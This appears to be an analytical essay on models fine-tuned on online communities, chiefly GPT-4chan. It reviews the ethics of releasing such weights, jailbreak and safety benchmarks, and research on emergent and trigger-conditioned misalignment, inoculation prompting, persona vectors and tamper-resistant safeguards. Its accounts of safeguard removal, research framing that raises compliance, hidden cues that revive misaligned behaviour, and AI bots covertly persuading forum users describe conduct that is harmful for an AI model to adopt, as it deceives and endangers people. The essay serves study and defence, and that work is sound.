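A community's writing style seems to transfer more easily than its facts. The evidence is limited to one team's keyword count and a single decisive question, but it is consistent with reports from the makers of the imitation bots, who mostly describe success with tone. Judging these models by how authentic they sound may therefore be risky, because a model that has picked up a community's confident style without its knowledge can mislead members more effectively than one that sounds like an outsider.

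The makers later switched to a Qwen3 model, which they describe as more likely to answer "I don't know". They compared a few answers informally and changed the starting model and the training settings at once, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the community's text.

### Fan fiction and ideological projects

Fandoms produce a lot of text and have strong norms about tagging and spoilers, but well-documented models trained on a single fandom are hard to find. *‘GPT-2 fiction’ directory*, part of the writer Gwern Branwen's online archive, lists a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from January 2020 trained on Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site. The file name shows that the model exists but not how it behaved. Archive of Our Own also covers thousands of fandoms, so it is a poor example of a single community. No comparable case from 2025 or 2026 is widely known, although fans may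 well have trained such models and shared them privately.

Projects with a political purpose are also thinly documented. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research network, has described plans by 4chan users to build language models that share their politics. The FuehrerLLM project was still at an early stage when it was reported in 2026. Plans and early projects are evidence of intent, but they can't show whether the resulting models work or persuade anyone.

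Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, found early signs of violent extremists customising basic chatbots, but judged that a full "terrorist GPT" for radicalising and recruiting people would take computing power and skills beyond most terrorist groups. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to building a chatbot that talks like a given community, because a hobbyist can now train one for tens of dollars. Wells's scepticism may still hold for recruitment campaigns, because running one takes more than a model.

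### Which cases become known

People hear about a model when it shocks or amuses somebody. Suppose that a share $q$ of all models fine-tuned on a community turn out strikingly hostile, that a hostile model becomes publicly known with probability $r_1$, and that a dull one does so with probability $r_0$. The share of hostile models among the known ones is then

$$\frac{q\,r_1}{q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0}$$

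With invented values of 5% for $q$, 50% for $r_1$ and 1% for $r_0$, hostile models would make up 72% of the known cases but only 5% of all models. The true values are unknown, so a list of famous examples cannot be used to estimate how often training on a community produces a hostile model. A growing list also does not show that the problem is growing, because fine-tuning has become much cheaper and the total number of models has presumably risen.

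The choice of communities adds a second distortion. Kilcher and frzr-labs picked /pol/ because of its reputation, and few people would write an article about a model trained on a hobby forum. Even a complete account of the 4chan models would not show what happens when models are fine-tuned on the ordinary forums, hobby groups and support groups that make up most online communities.

Download counts don't measure how much people use these models. Yotsuba's page showed 6 downloads in a month and Assistant_Pepe 32B's showed 454, but neither figure includes copies on other sites or visits to a hosted version. Researchers could estimate how common hostility is by running the same tests on a random sample of community-trained models from Hugging Face. This would remove the bias toward famous models but still miss those that people keep on their own computers.

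## The argument that publishing such a model does harm

Kilcher trained a model on /pol/, let bots post its output there, and published the weights. Each of these acts needs a separate defence. Most of the anger in 2022 was about the bots.

That June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the deployment, and it had 360 signatures by July 5. They granted that somebody might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they called it irresponsible to post more than 30,000 messages without revealing that a bot had written them. Two of the signatories, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, had helped compile the archive that Kilcher used, so they hardly objected to all research on such text. The letter has no separate argument about publishing the weights. Analytics India Magazine said that condemning a single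 independent researcher this way seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected to both the free downloads and the bots. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, Oakden-Rayner argued that no ethics board would have approved the bots, because they exposed people, many of them teenagers, to harmful text without their knowledge or consent. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, not an academic. That may explain why no board reviewed the project, but people subjected to an experiment have the same interest in being asked for consent, whoever runs it.

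The objection about consent doesn't automatically apply to publishing. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is experimenting on nobody. Oakden-Rayner's case against free access instead used the bots as evidence of what a downloader might do. Set out in full, that case has five premises:

1. The model produces hostile text much as the community's members would.
2. Publishing the weights lets other people produce such text cheaply and in large amounts.
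3. The text reaches people who didn't choose to read it, or hardens the views of people who did.
4. The resulting harm exceeds what the same people could do with existing tools.
5. The benefits of publishing don't outweigh this added harm.

If all five are true, publishing does more harm than good. A defender of publication needs to refute only one.

### How hostile the text is

Cramer got offensive text in three of four trials and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate of offensive text runs from 19% to 99%. Kilcher's claim that the posts were mild is no better supported.

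The argument does not require a high rate of hostile posts. Even if only 4% were hostile, the bots wrote 1,200 hostile posts within a few days. There is little evidence that fine-tuned models amplify a community's hostility, but the argument does not require that either, because a model that merely matches /pol/ is hostile enough to do harm.

The premise is false for most communities, though. The bicycle forum's model might give bad advice about bearings, but it wouldn't produce much abuse. An argument against publishing it would need other grounds, such as whether the members consented.

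### Cheap text and the cost of posting it

The Gradient argues that what Kilcher released would help someone who can program but knows little about AI. In an interview with Vice, Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, wondered what a coordinated team of a hundred could do, given that one person had produced so many posts.

Kilcher replied that generating text is only part of running a bot. He hadn't released the bots' code, most websites require accounts, and even 4chan had eventually blocked him. This is a fair point. If accounts and blocks limit a person to 50 posts a day, a model that can write 5,000 makes little difference. But withholding the code achieves less than it did in 2022, because coding assistants can now write a posting program. They can do this for users of any model, so they increase the total possible harm but not GPT-4chan's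 share of it.

Kilcher remarked that the model was hard to aim at a chosen target. That is less reassuring about untargeted abuse, which doesn't require the model to stay on topic.

### What the text does to its readers

Kilcher argued that the posts changed nothing for users of /pol/, who expect bots and very bad language. Even if he was right about that board, anyone with the weights can post the output elsewhere, including in a support group whose members expect neither bots nor such language.

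Critics worry that the posts reinforce what willing readers already believe. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind according to Fortune (2022), argued that the bots had strengthened the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking, which does its damage cumulatively. If the posts do harm in the same way, the harm could be real even though nobody could identify the documented victim Kilcher demanded. But epidemiologists established the dangers of smoke by comparing people who had breathed it with people who hadn't, and the analogy is no substitute for a similar comparison for hostile posts.

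In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had language models comment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where members post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. They had fine-tuned one version on earlier award-winning comments, so it had learned a style of arguing that the community rewards. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, that version changed the poster's mind in about 9% of cases, compared with about 3% for members' comments. Unmodified models that saw only the post succeeded in about 17%.

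The community-trained model was more persuasive than the forum's members but only about half as persuasive as models with no such training. This is evidence against the idea that a model is dangerous because it sounds like an insider. But the forum was civil and its members had invited argument, and a hostile model that agrees with its readers may have a different effect. Moderators and members protested that they had never consented, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish the study.

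Tests of radicalisation have so far looked more at chatbots than at their users. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. The benchmark tests how 11 chatbots respond to someone with a grievance. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from the foundation's partner Digital Public Square, explains that the conversations are simulated and that some glorify terrorist attacks. Such a test can show that a model encourages violence, but not whether the encouragement would influence a real person. Running a forum model and its original through the same conversations would at least show whether fine-tuning had made the encouragement more frequent.

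### What a downloader could already do

Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that was unique to GPT-4chan and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words couldn't have caused. He was both demanding proof of past harm and claiming that the model added nothing to what was already possible.

The demand for proof is the weaker part. Kilcher repeated that demand on Twitter when the model had been public for only three days. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that someone who throws petrol-station gift cards over a prison wall has done something foolish even if no parolee has started a fire yet.

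The claim about existing tools is harder to answer. The Gradient's reply is that people could get hate speech out of GPT-J with some work, and GPT-4chan saved them the work. How much that matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it:

$$M = n_{\text{new}}\,h + n_{\text{switch}}\,(h - h_0)$$

Here $h$ is the number of hostile posts each abusive user makes with the published model, and $h_0$ is the number the same person would make with the best alternative. Of these users, $n_{\text{switch}}$ would have used that alternative if the model had not been published, and $n_{\text{new}}$ would have used no alternative.

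Suppose that 50 people use a published model for abuse and make 1,200 posts each. Without it, ten of them would have made no abusive posts, and the other forty would have made 1,000 each with a clumsier tool. Together they made 60,000 hostile posts with the model, 20,000 more than they would have made without it. A critic who counts all 60,000 overstates the harm, while Kilcher's argument from existing tools leaves out the 12,000 posts by the ten newcomers and the 8,000 extra posts by the other forty.

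### Tests of models that anyone can download

$M$ gets smaller as the alternatives get better. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). Researchers gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. ADL published the results that December in *The Safety Divide*.

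The models produced harmful content 14% of the time when asked for Holocaust denial material and 68% of the time when asked about untraceable guns and silencers. No model refused a prompt based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory. When asked for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, the models gave harmful responses 44% of the time, although many of the details were wrong. The ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 got 57 and Microsoft's Phi-4 got 84. It left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b out of most results because that model refused nearly everything.

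These rates are rough because the scoring program treated words such as "weapon" and "racist" as signs of harm. It could therefore penalise a reply that condemned racism, and human review may not have caught every mistake. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o (75 versus 94), which the ADL thinks may reflect a policy of giving partial answers instead of refusing. Gilson adds in the headline of *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* that tricking them takes "a really elaborate prompt". Some of the prompts were disguised, for example as a research report, but another asked directly why a stereotype about Jews and money was true.

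Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, tested whether models would help with a different kind of misuse, planning attacks. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that in the first round, about a third of responses from 27 models gave a would-be attacker more than a web search easily would. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Whether a model was open or closed did not determine how well it did.

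By October 2026 the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). That is a strict standard. The sample also included models with their safeguards removed, all of which failed, so three in five isn't the failure rate for models as their publishers released them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in Meta's version and about 3 in an altered one, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026).

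Together these results weaken the case against publishing one more fine-tuned model. Some stock models write hateful material when asked, and people who are refused can look for an altered copy. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertising uncensored or unprotected models. Hateful characters are also available ready-made. Swindle (2025) reports in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* that the Middle East Media Research Institute, a monitoring group, had found chatbots programmed to speak in Hitler's style. Someone wanting to flood a message board with abuse in 2026 therefore has many alternatives to a 4chan model.

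The results on attack planning are less relevant here than those on antisemitism. A model that refuses every question about explosives could still write insults, and a forum model that writes insults may be useless for planning an attack. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, but these concern practical help rather than a community's voice. It found no evidence that extremists had used the models it tested in October, apart from one extremist chatbot.

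### What a ready-made voice may add

A permissive stock model writes abuse when somebody asks for it, but GPT-4chan reportedly produced a rant in reply to "hi". People who download a model like GPT-4chan out of curiosity and connect it to a group chat can therefore expose others to abuse without meaning to, which is much less likely with a stock model. These users belong in $n_{\text{new}}$, because they would never have asked another model for hostile text.

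A fine-tuned model also comes with slang, running jokes and shared suspicions that would be tedious to describe in a prompt, and its posts may be harder to recognise as an outsider's. This advantage over prompting is probably small for famous communities. In experiments by Gerard and colleagues, a model given a one-sentence prompt imitated Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers almost as well as a fine-tuned one did. The advantage should be greater for obscure groups, since Lin and Wei found that models are worse at predicting what small subreddits prefer. Models of little-known hostile groups may therefore add more risk than another model of /pol/, although they attract far less attention.

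Judging each release only against what already exists also overlooks the cumulative effect. If 29,000 models are available, the next one adds almost nothing, as its publisher can truthfully say. Most of the earlier publishers could have said the same, yet the whole collection makes an uncensored model very easy to find.

*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a forum post with the same headline as Vice's article, suggests GPT-4chan as a case study in the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If 100 people could each publish a harmful model, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it harmless, the chance that at least one publishes it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Makers of such models therefore have a reason to consult others before publishing, even when they expect little harm themselves.

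### Responsibility for other people's use

A reader commenting on the article in The Algorithmic Bridge rejects the argument without disputing how much harm follows. The commenter argues that if someone uses GPT-4chan to hurt people, that person alone is responsible. In the commenter's view, sharing a model only tells others how to use mathematics for some purpose, nobody has a right to keep others ignorant, and no right is violated until a specific individual is harmed.

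More than one person can be responsible for the same harm. We blame the arsonist for a fire, and we may also blame whoever supplied the petrol after hearing the plan. A supplier's responsibility depends on how foreseeable the misuse was and how much legitimate use the product has. A general model such as GPT-J has many legitimate uses, so its developers have a good defence when somebody misuses it. Kilcher's defence was weaker, because he called his model "the most horrible model on the internet" and offered it to anyone.

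The comment identifies a real limit. A duty never to publish anything someone might misuse would also rule out the archive of /pol/ posts, many papers on hate speech, and GPT-J.

### Benefits, and which of them need publication

Delangue gave several reasons for initially keeping the model up. Researchers could test what training on such data does and compare the result with GPT-3. The model drew attention to the risks, and its TruthfulQA score raised questions about the benchmark. The model could also help people study parts of the web that are sometimes already in the training data of large models. Someone who wants to filter out that text needs to know what it does to a model.

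Such a model could also plausibly be used to train detectors, because it can generate examples of hostility that real datasets lack. The Gradient names four projects that used models to generate hate speech for this purpose, including the dataset ToxiGen. None of them released a model trained to generate hate speech. The researchers got most of the benefit by training or prompting a model and sharing their findings, so this use is a better argument for training such a model than for publishing it without restrictions.

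Oakden-Rayner proposed sharing such models as medical researchers share patient data. Applicants describe their project and sign an agreement, and for MIMIC, a medical dataset, they must also pass a course in research ethics. The Gradient points out that Kilcher could have offered the weights to researchers on request, as he did with the bots' logs. Hugging Face eventually decided to keep the model blocked because it couldn't find a licence or gate that would ensure research use only. That is a very demanding condition, and a gate that stops most misuse can still be worthwhile.

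Some benefits are unrelated to hate speech. For example, researchers can question a model of a community without contacting or quoting its members. Chu and colleagues gave an eating-disorder questionnaire to models instead of to vulnerable people. But if a model repeats what members wrote, as Jiang and colleagues' models often did, publishing it could expose the people it was supposed to protect.

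New moderators could practise on a forum model before they deal with real arguments. They might try several responses to a simulated regular who is rude to beginners and see which ones calm the thread, without involving a real newcomer. The practice would only be useful if the model reacted to moderators as members do, and it can learn little about that from archives with the moderators' notices removed.

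Communities may also want a model that doesn't sound like a corporate assistant. Speakers of a minority dialect could use one that writes as they do, and a group of friends could keep a record of its humour. Classifiers misjudge dialect and friendly insults, so a ban on hostile models could hurt these groups most if officials or hosts rely on toxicity scores. It could block a harmless dialect model and allow a politely worded one that encourages eating disorders.

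People also have some claim to build a model of their own group simply because they want one. The claim is strongest for someone like taskylizard, who trained a bot on one person's messages and ran it on a server of acquaintances. That claim easily justifies training a model and using it privately. It is a weaker justification for publishing the weights, because strangers can then imitate how the group writes, and the group can't undo that.

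### The members whose words the model uses

Community members can object to a model even if it writes nothing hostile. JURIST's *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025) lists the unauthorised use of public data among the concerns about chatbots. In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of a million posts from the social network Bluesky, then removed it and apologised after users protested that nobody had asked them. Earlier, Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda had repeated to strangers what people had written in private messages.

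A member who accepted human readers in 2015 did not thereby agree to have their posts used to train a model that answers in the forum's name. This is the objection to the usual defence that forum posts are public and anyone may read them, learn from them and imitate their style. On the bicycle forum, Tess might be glad that her advice reaches more people, while Odile might resent a model that has learned to dismiss hers. Someone who wrote about an illness in a support group has more to fear than either, because a model trained on those posts could reproduce identifying details.

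Asking for permission is hard. Many members of an old forum have left. Posters on /pol/ are anonymous, so Kilcher couldn't have asked most of them. A small server can hold a vote of its current members, but the majority can't waive the privacy of someone who voted no. The maker can leave out the posts of anyone who objects before training. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, a member who changes their mind can no longer withdraw their posts.

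## Safeguards applied during fine-tuning or built into the weights

The person who fine-tunes an open-weight model chooses the data, the settings and whether to test the result, so any safeguard applied during fine-tuning is voluntary. Such safeguards can help the makers of a bicycle forum's assistant, but they do not stop someone who wants a hostile model. The publisher puts built-in safeguards into the weights before release, intending them to survive fine-tuning by someone unwilling to cooperate.

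Most voluntary safeguards make a fine-tuned model less like the community whose text it was trained on. This is a drawback for people who mean no harm, because they train on that text to get a model that resembles the community.

### Filtering out hostile posts

Suppose that the bicycle forum's archive has 10,000 replies and that members have read them all. They count 400 hostile ones, of which 280 are openly abusive and 120 rely on irony, such as "brilliant plan, do tell us about the hospital food". Another 500 are friendly but full of swearing and mock insults. The other 9,100 are plain. A classifier gives every reply a toxicity score, and the trainer deletes those above a threshold. With invented but plausible detection rates, these replies remain:

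| Kind of reply | Whole archive | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 280 | 28 | 14 |
| Ironic hostility | 120 | 102 | 72 |
| Friendly slang | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Plain | 9,100 | 9,009 | 8,645 |
| Hostile share | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter deletes 561 replies, of which 291 are harmless, including 200 in friendly slang. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 deletes 44 more hostile replies and 564 more harmless ones, or about 13 harmless replies for each hostile one. At that threshold the filter has deleted four fifths of the slang, and the model will sound much less like the forum. If mainly one group of members uses the slang, the classifier's errors over dialect will remove that group's way of writing first.

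The remaining hostility is also more often ironic. Irony accounts for 78% of the hostile replies that pass the 0.5 threshold, compared with 30% of those in the whole archive. A model trained on the filtered replies should be hostile less often, but mostly in a way that this classifier rarely detects. If the trainer then tests the model with the same classifier, the test will underestimate its hostility. Filtering had a similar effect on DialoGPT, whose offensive replies seldom contained profanity.

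Two changes would make the filter less crude. Members could read the 561 flagged replies and restore the harmless ones, which would take an evening. The trainer could also keep hostile posts as context but exclude them from the loss, so that the model still learns how a patient member calms an argument.

A filter for hostile content will not catch harmful training data that is polite in tone. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on datasets that each asserted one false outcome of a recent event. Some of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any such dataset, and a judge model flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice.

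### Mixing in safety examples

Another approach is to keep the archive unchanged and add examples of good conduct to the training data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless requests and answers into four harmful datasets, in amounts from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made the models less coherent.

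Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and a misaligned one finds unlikely, and scored each by

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops a few very easy answers from dominating the ranking. Training on high-scoring examples penalises a model for drifting toward a bad character. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them. Training on the remaining examples gave the best overall results of any method they compared.

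All the added examples are written in an assistant's voice, though, so a forum model trained on them may end up with two voices or a blend. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the model's resemblance to the community.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for any departure from the original model:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the training text, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty prevented misalignment well, but it hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required behaviour far from the original model's. Imitating a forum also requires such behaviour, and the penalty applies equally to Tess's slang and to somebody's cruelty, so it is a poor fit for this purpose.

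### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two groups published a method that keeps the hostile posts in the training data and adds an instruction requesting that hostility. Each training example opens with a line such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", which is left out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the method works because the instruction already makes a rude reply probable, so the loss is low from the start and training puts less pressure on the model's default manner to change.

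Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a rough formula:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{instructed}})$$

$T$ is the strength of a trait. $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are its strength in the model without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{instructed}}$ is its strength in the original model when given the instruction, and $T_{\text{data}}$ is its level in the training text. The factor $k$ measures how well training under the instruction carries over to ordinary use, and it was close to 1 in their small-scale tests. Suppose a forum's replies average 0.36 for harassment, and the original model averages 0.05 normally and 0.30 when told to be mean. With $k$ at 0.9, inoculated training raises the model's usual score only to about 0.10, whereas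 ordinary training would raise it to 0.36.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method by training an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 r/changemyview replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of their five instructions lowered the harassment score more than normal training followed by a request for politeness. Strongly worded instructions worked better than mild ones. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive, although the judge model may simply have scored civil arguments higher. Even when asked to be mean, the inoculated model wrote less abusive replies than one trained without the instruction.

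The method can separate traits that always occur together in the training data. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When later prompted without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A trainer might hope to use the same method to remove a forum's insults while keeping its jokes.

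Inoculating a model by asking for an unwanted trait during training works less well when the instruction also brings out a wanted trait. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against brevity, it still learned playfulness. When they inoculated against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. On a forum where most of the humour is sarcastic, an instruction to be sarcastic could prevent the model from learning the humour.

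The exact wording of the inoculation prompt matters too. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it work much less well. The trainer also has to know which trait to name, and preliminary runs suggested that the effect fades over longer training. On civil replies from the same subreddit, inoculation made the model worse at following instructions.

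Some hobbyists may have inoculated models by accident. Miller's training examples all included an instruction to be rude, so when prompted without that instruction, the resulting model may have been more polite than one trained on the messages alone.

### Screening and steering with persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed screening training data with persona vectors, the activation directions that correspond to traits. The trainer runs the data through the original model and measures how far its activations lie along a vector, and can then inspect or discard the examples that score highest for rudeness or malice. Because the model processes the whole reply in context, this could in principle catch irony that a classifier given isolated posts would miss.

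Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vector scores can flag two datasets as false without distinguishing which will cause more misalignment. They created two false datasets for each of 12 events, one by telling a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a coherent world in which that outcome was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet the two scored about equally on every persona vector, including the one for evil.

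Misalignment tracked how strongly the model still represented the true outcome after training (correlation 0.96 for the first version, leaving out one exceptional event). The researchers' explanation is that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert what it doesn't believe. A conspiracy forum, whose posts support one another, may be closer to the second version. A model fine-tuned on it might then be less malicious than expected but more thoroughly convinced of the forum's claims.

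Vectors can also act during training. Preventive steering adds the unwanted trait to the activations at every step:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ the strength. Adding a rudeness vector during training lowers the loss on rude replies without the weights having to learn rudeness, and the trainer stops adding $v$ afterward. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented broad misalignment and kept answers coherent. It also weakened the narrow behaviour in the training data, which the maker of a forum model often wants to keep. Under reinforcement learning, it could stop a model from learning its task at all.

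A third use is to subtract a trait while the finished model runs. Vetter and colleagues did this with single features from a sparse autoencoder. After harmful training on three subjects, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers between 17% and 28% of the time, and subtracting one feature lowered this to about 1%. But the features best at causing misalignment were often poor at removing it. The correction isn't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model without the steering program gets the uncorrected version.

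### Testing before release

A model that passes a general test can still have learned the behavior the trainer tried to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary open-ended questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

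The same pattern appeared with insecure code under several safeguards. In the first three rows of the table, the cue is an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. In the last row, it is a note that the material is for a class.

| Safeguard | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ordinary chat mixed in | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% ordinary chat mixed in | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
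| 10,000 ordinary chats afterward | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in ordinary chat hid most of the problem without removing it. Training on ordinary chat afterward worked much better, though a trace remained. In the last row, the educational purpose itself became a cue for misalignment, which complicates Betley and colleagues' earlier finding that such a purpose prevents it. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect, so the result varies between models.

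Inoculation can also leave cues that bring the unwanted behavior back. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a prompt describing it as "a malicious, evil assistant", it gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions, such as to be a direct, honest assistant. It did so especially often when instructed to tell it like it is and reflect the tone of the post, which is close to the wording xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, inoculation mostly stopped a model from calling itself Hitler, but using the inoculation line as a prompt brought the habit back in nearly every reply, and a line saying the exact opposite quite often did too.

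The cues were weaker when a model trained on answers it had written itself. After inoculated training on false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in about 12% of replies to the inoculation line, compared with 22% when another model had written the answers. This offers little reassurance about community models, because they train on forum posts they did not write.

For the bicycle model, the obvious cue is a prompt that looks like a forum thread. The model might answer a question about a parking fine politely, but answer contemptuously when the same question comes with usernames, quoted replies and forum slang. That may suit somebody who wants an imitation of the forum, but it is a serious fault in an assistant, because members will paste threads into it. We don't know how strong the effect would be, because none of Dubiński and colleagues' datasets came from a forum.

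A tester can ask every question twice, once plainly and once as a thread, like the matched pairs in the fish experiment. The test should also include any instruction used in training, along with its opposite. Testers should report rates for each question, because on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell as the share rose. They also need enough answers, because a test with 100 answers has a 66% chance of finding no cases if the true rate is 0.41%.

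### Forecasting side effects from the data

Predicting a dataset's effects before training on it would save money. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how far this is possible.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters estimated the probability that a given failure would clearly increase in a given model, and were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure increased gets a higher estimate than one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

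A more elaborate system scored 0.801 on new data and on models stronger than those it had learned from. It combined four numbers: how often the failure had followed other fine-tuning runs, how consistently the data pushed toward it, how broadly the data pushed toward misconduct of any kind, and how often the original model already chose the bad answer. It classified 69.7% of cases correctly when half of them were failures, but failures made up only about 22% of the actual test set. If the system is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about 40% of its warnings on that set would be correct, and 11% of the cases it cleared would be failures. This makes it useful for deciding which datasets to examine, but too weak to justify approving one.

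Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove examples from a real set of chat data. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, with one tie. In simulated conversations, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, deliberately built harder cases by using programs to search for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking exchanges that give a small model an unexpected habit. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, and the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested.

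Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read samples of the datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guesses, which did so well because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. On the stricter task of naming the behaviour that the search had aimed for, the model was right in 57% of trials, the researchers in 21%, and random guesses in 12.5%.

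The high score here is consistent with the poor ones in Chen and colleagues' study, because choosing among behaviours when at least one is known to occur is easier than judging whether a particular one will. Ye and colleagues also selected their datasets for being surprising, so the researchers' near-failure is weak evidence about typical data. Neither study used a community's posts. Someone who reads a forum archive and sees nothing alarming has some reason to feel confident about hostility, which is usually visible, but much less reason to feel confident about side effects elsewhere.

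### Safeguards in the weights

Anyone can choose not to use these methods, so publishers of open-weight models have looked for safeguards that would still work after someone else fine-tunes the model.

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and is meant to make an unwanted ability hard to restore. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, while activations for harmless text stay the same. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations in ways that provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. So far, these safeguards have usually failed after a modest amount of further training, probably because they suppress an ability without removing it.

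In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from ever learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed text about it from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched every document for listed terms. The stricter version of the filter discarded any document with at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the other version, a classifier reviewed such documents during the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

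The filtered models knew little about the removed subject and did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as models with the best earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues don't regard this as permanent protection, because someone able to do a little fine-tuning can usually do more. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards resisted every attack the researchers tried.

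### Why hostility is harder to remove than knowledge

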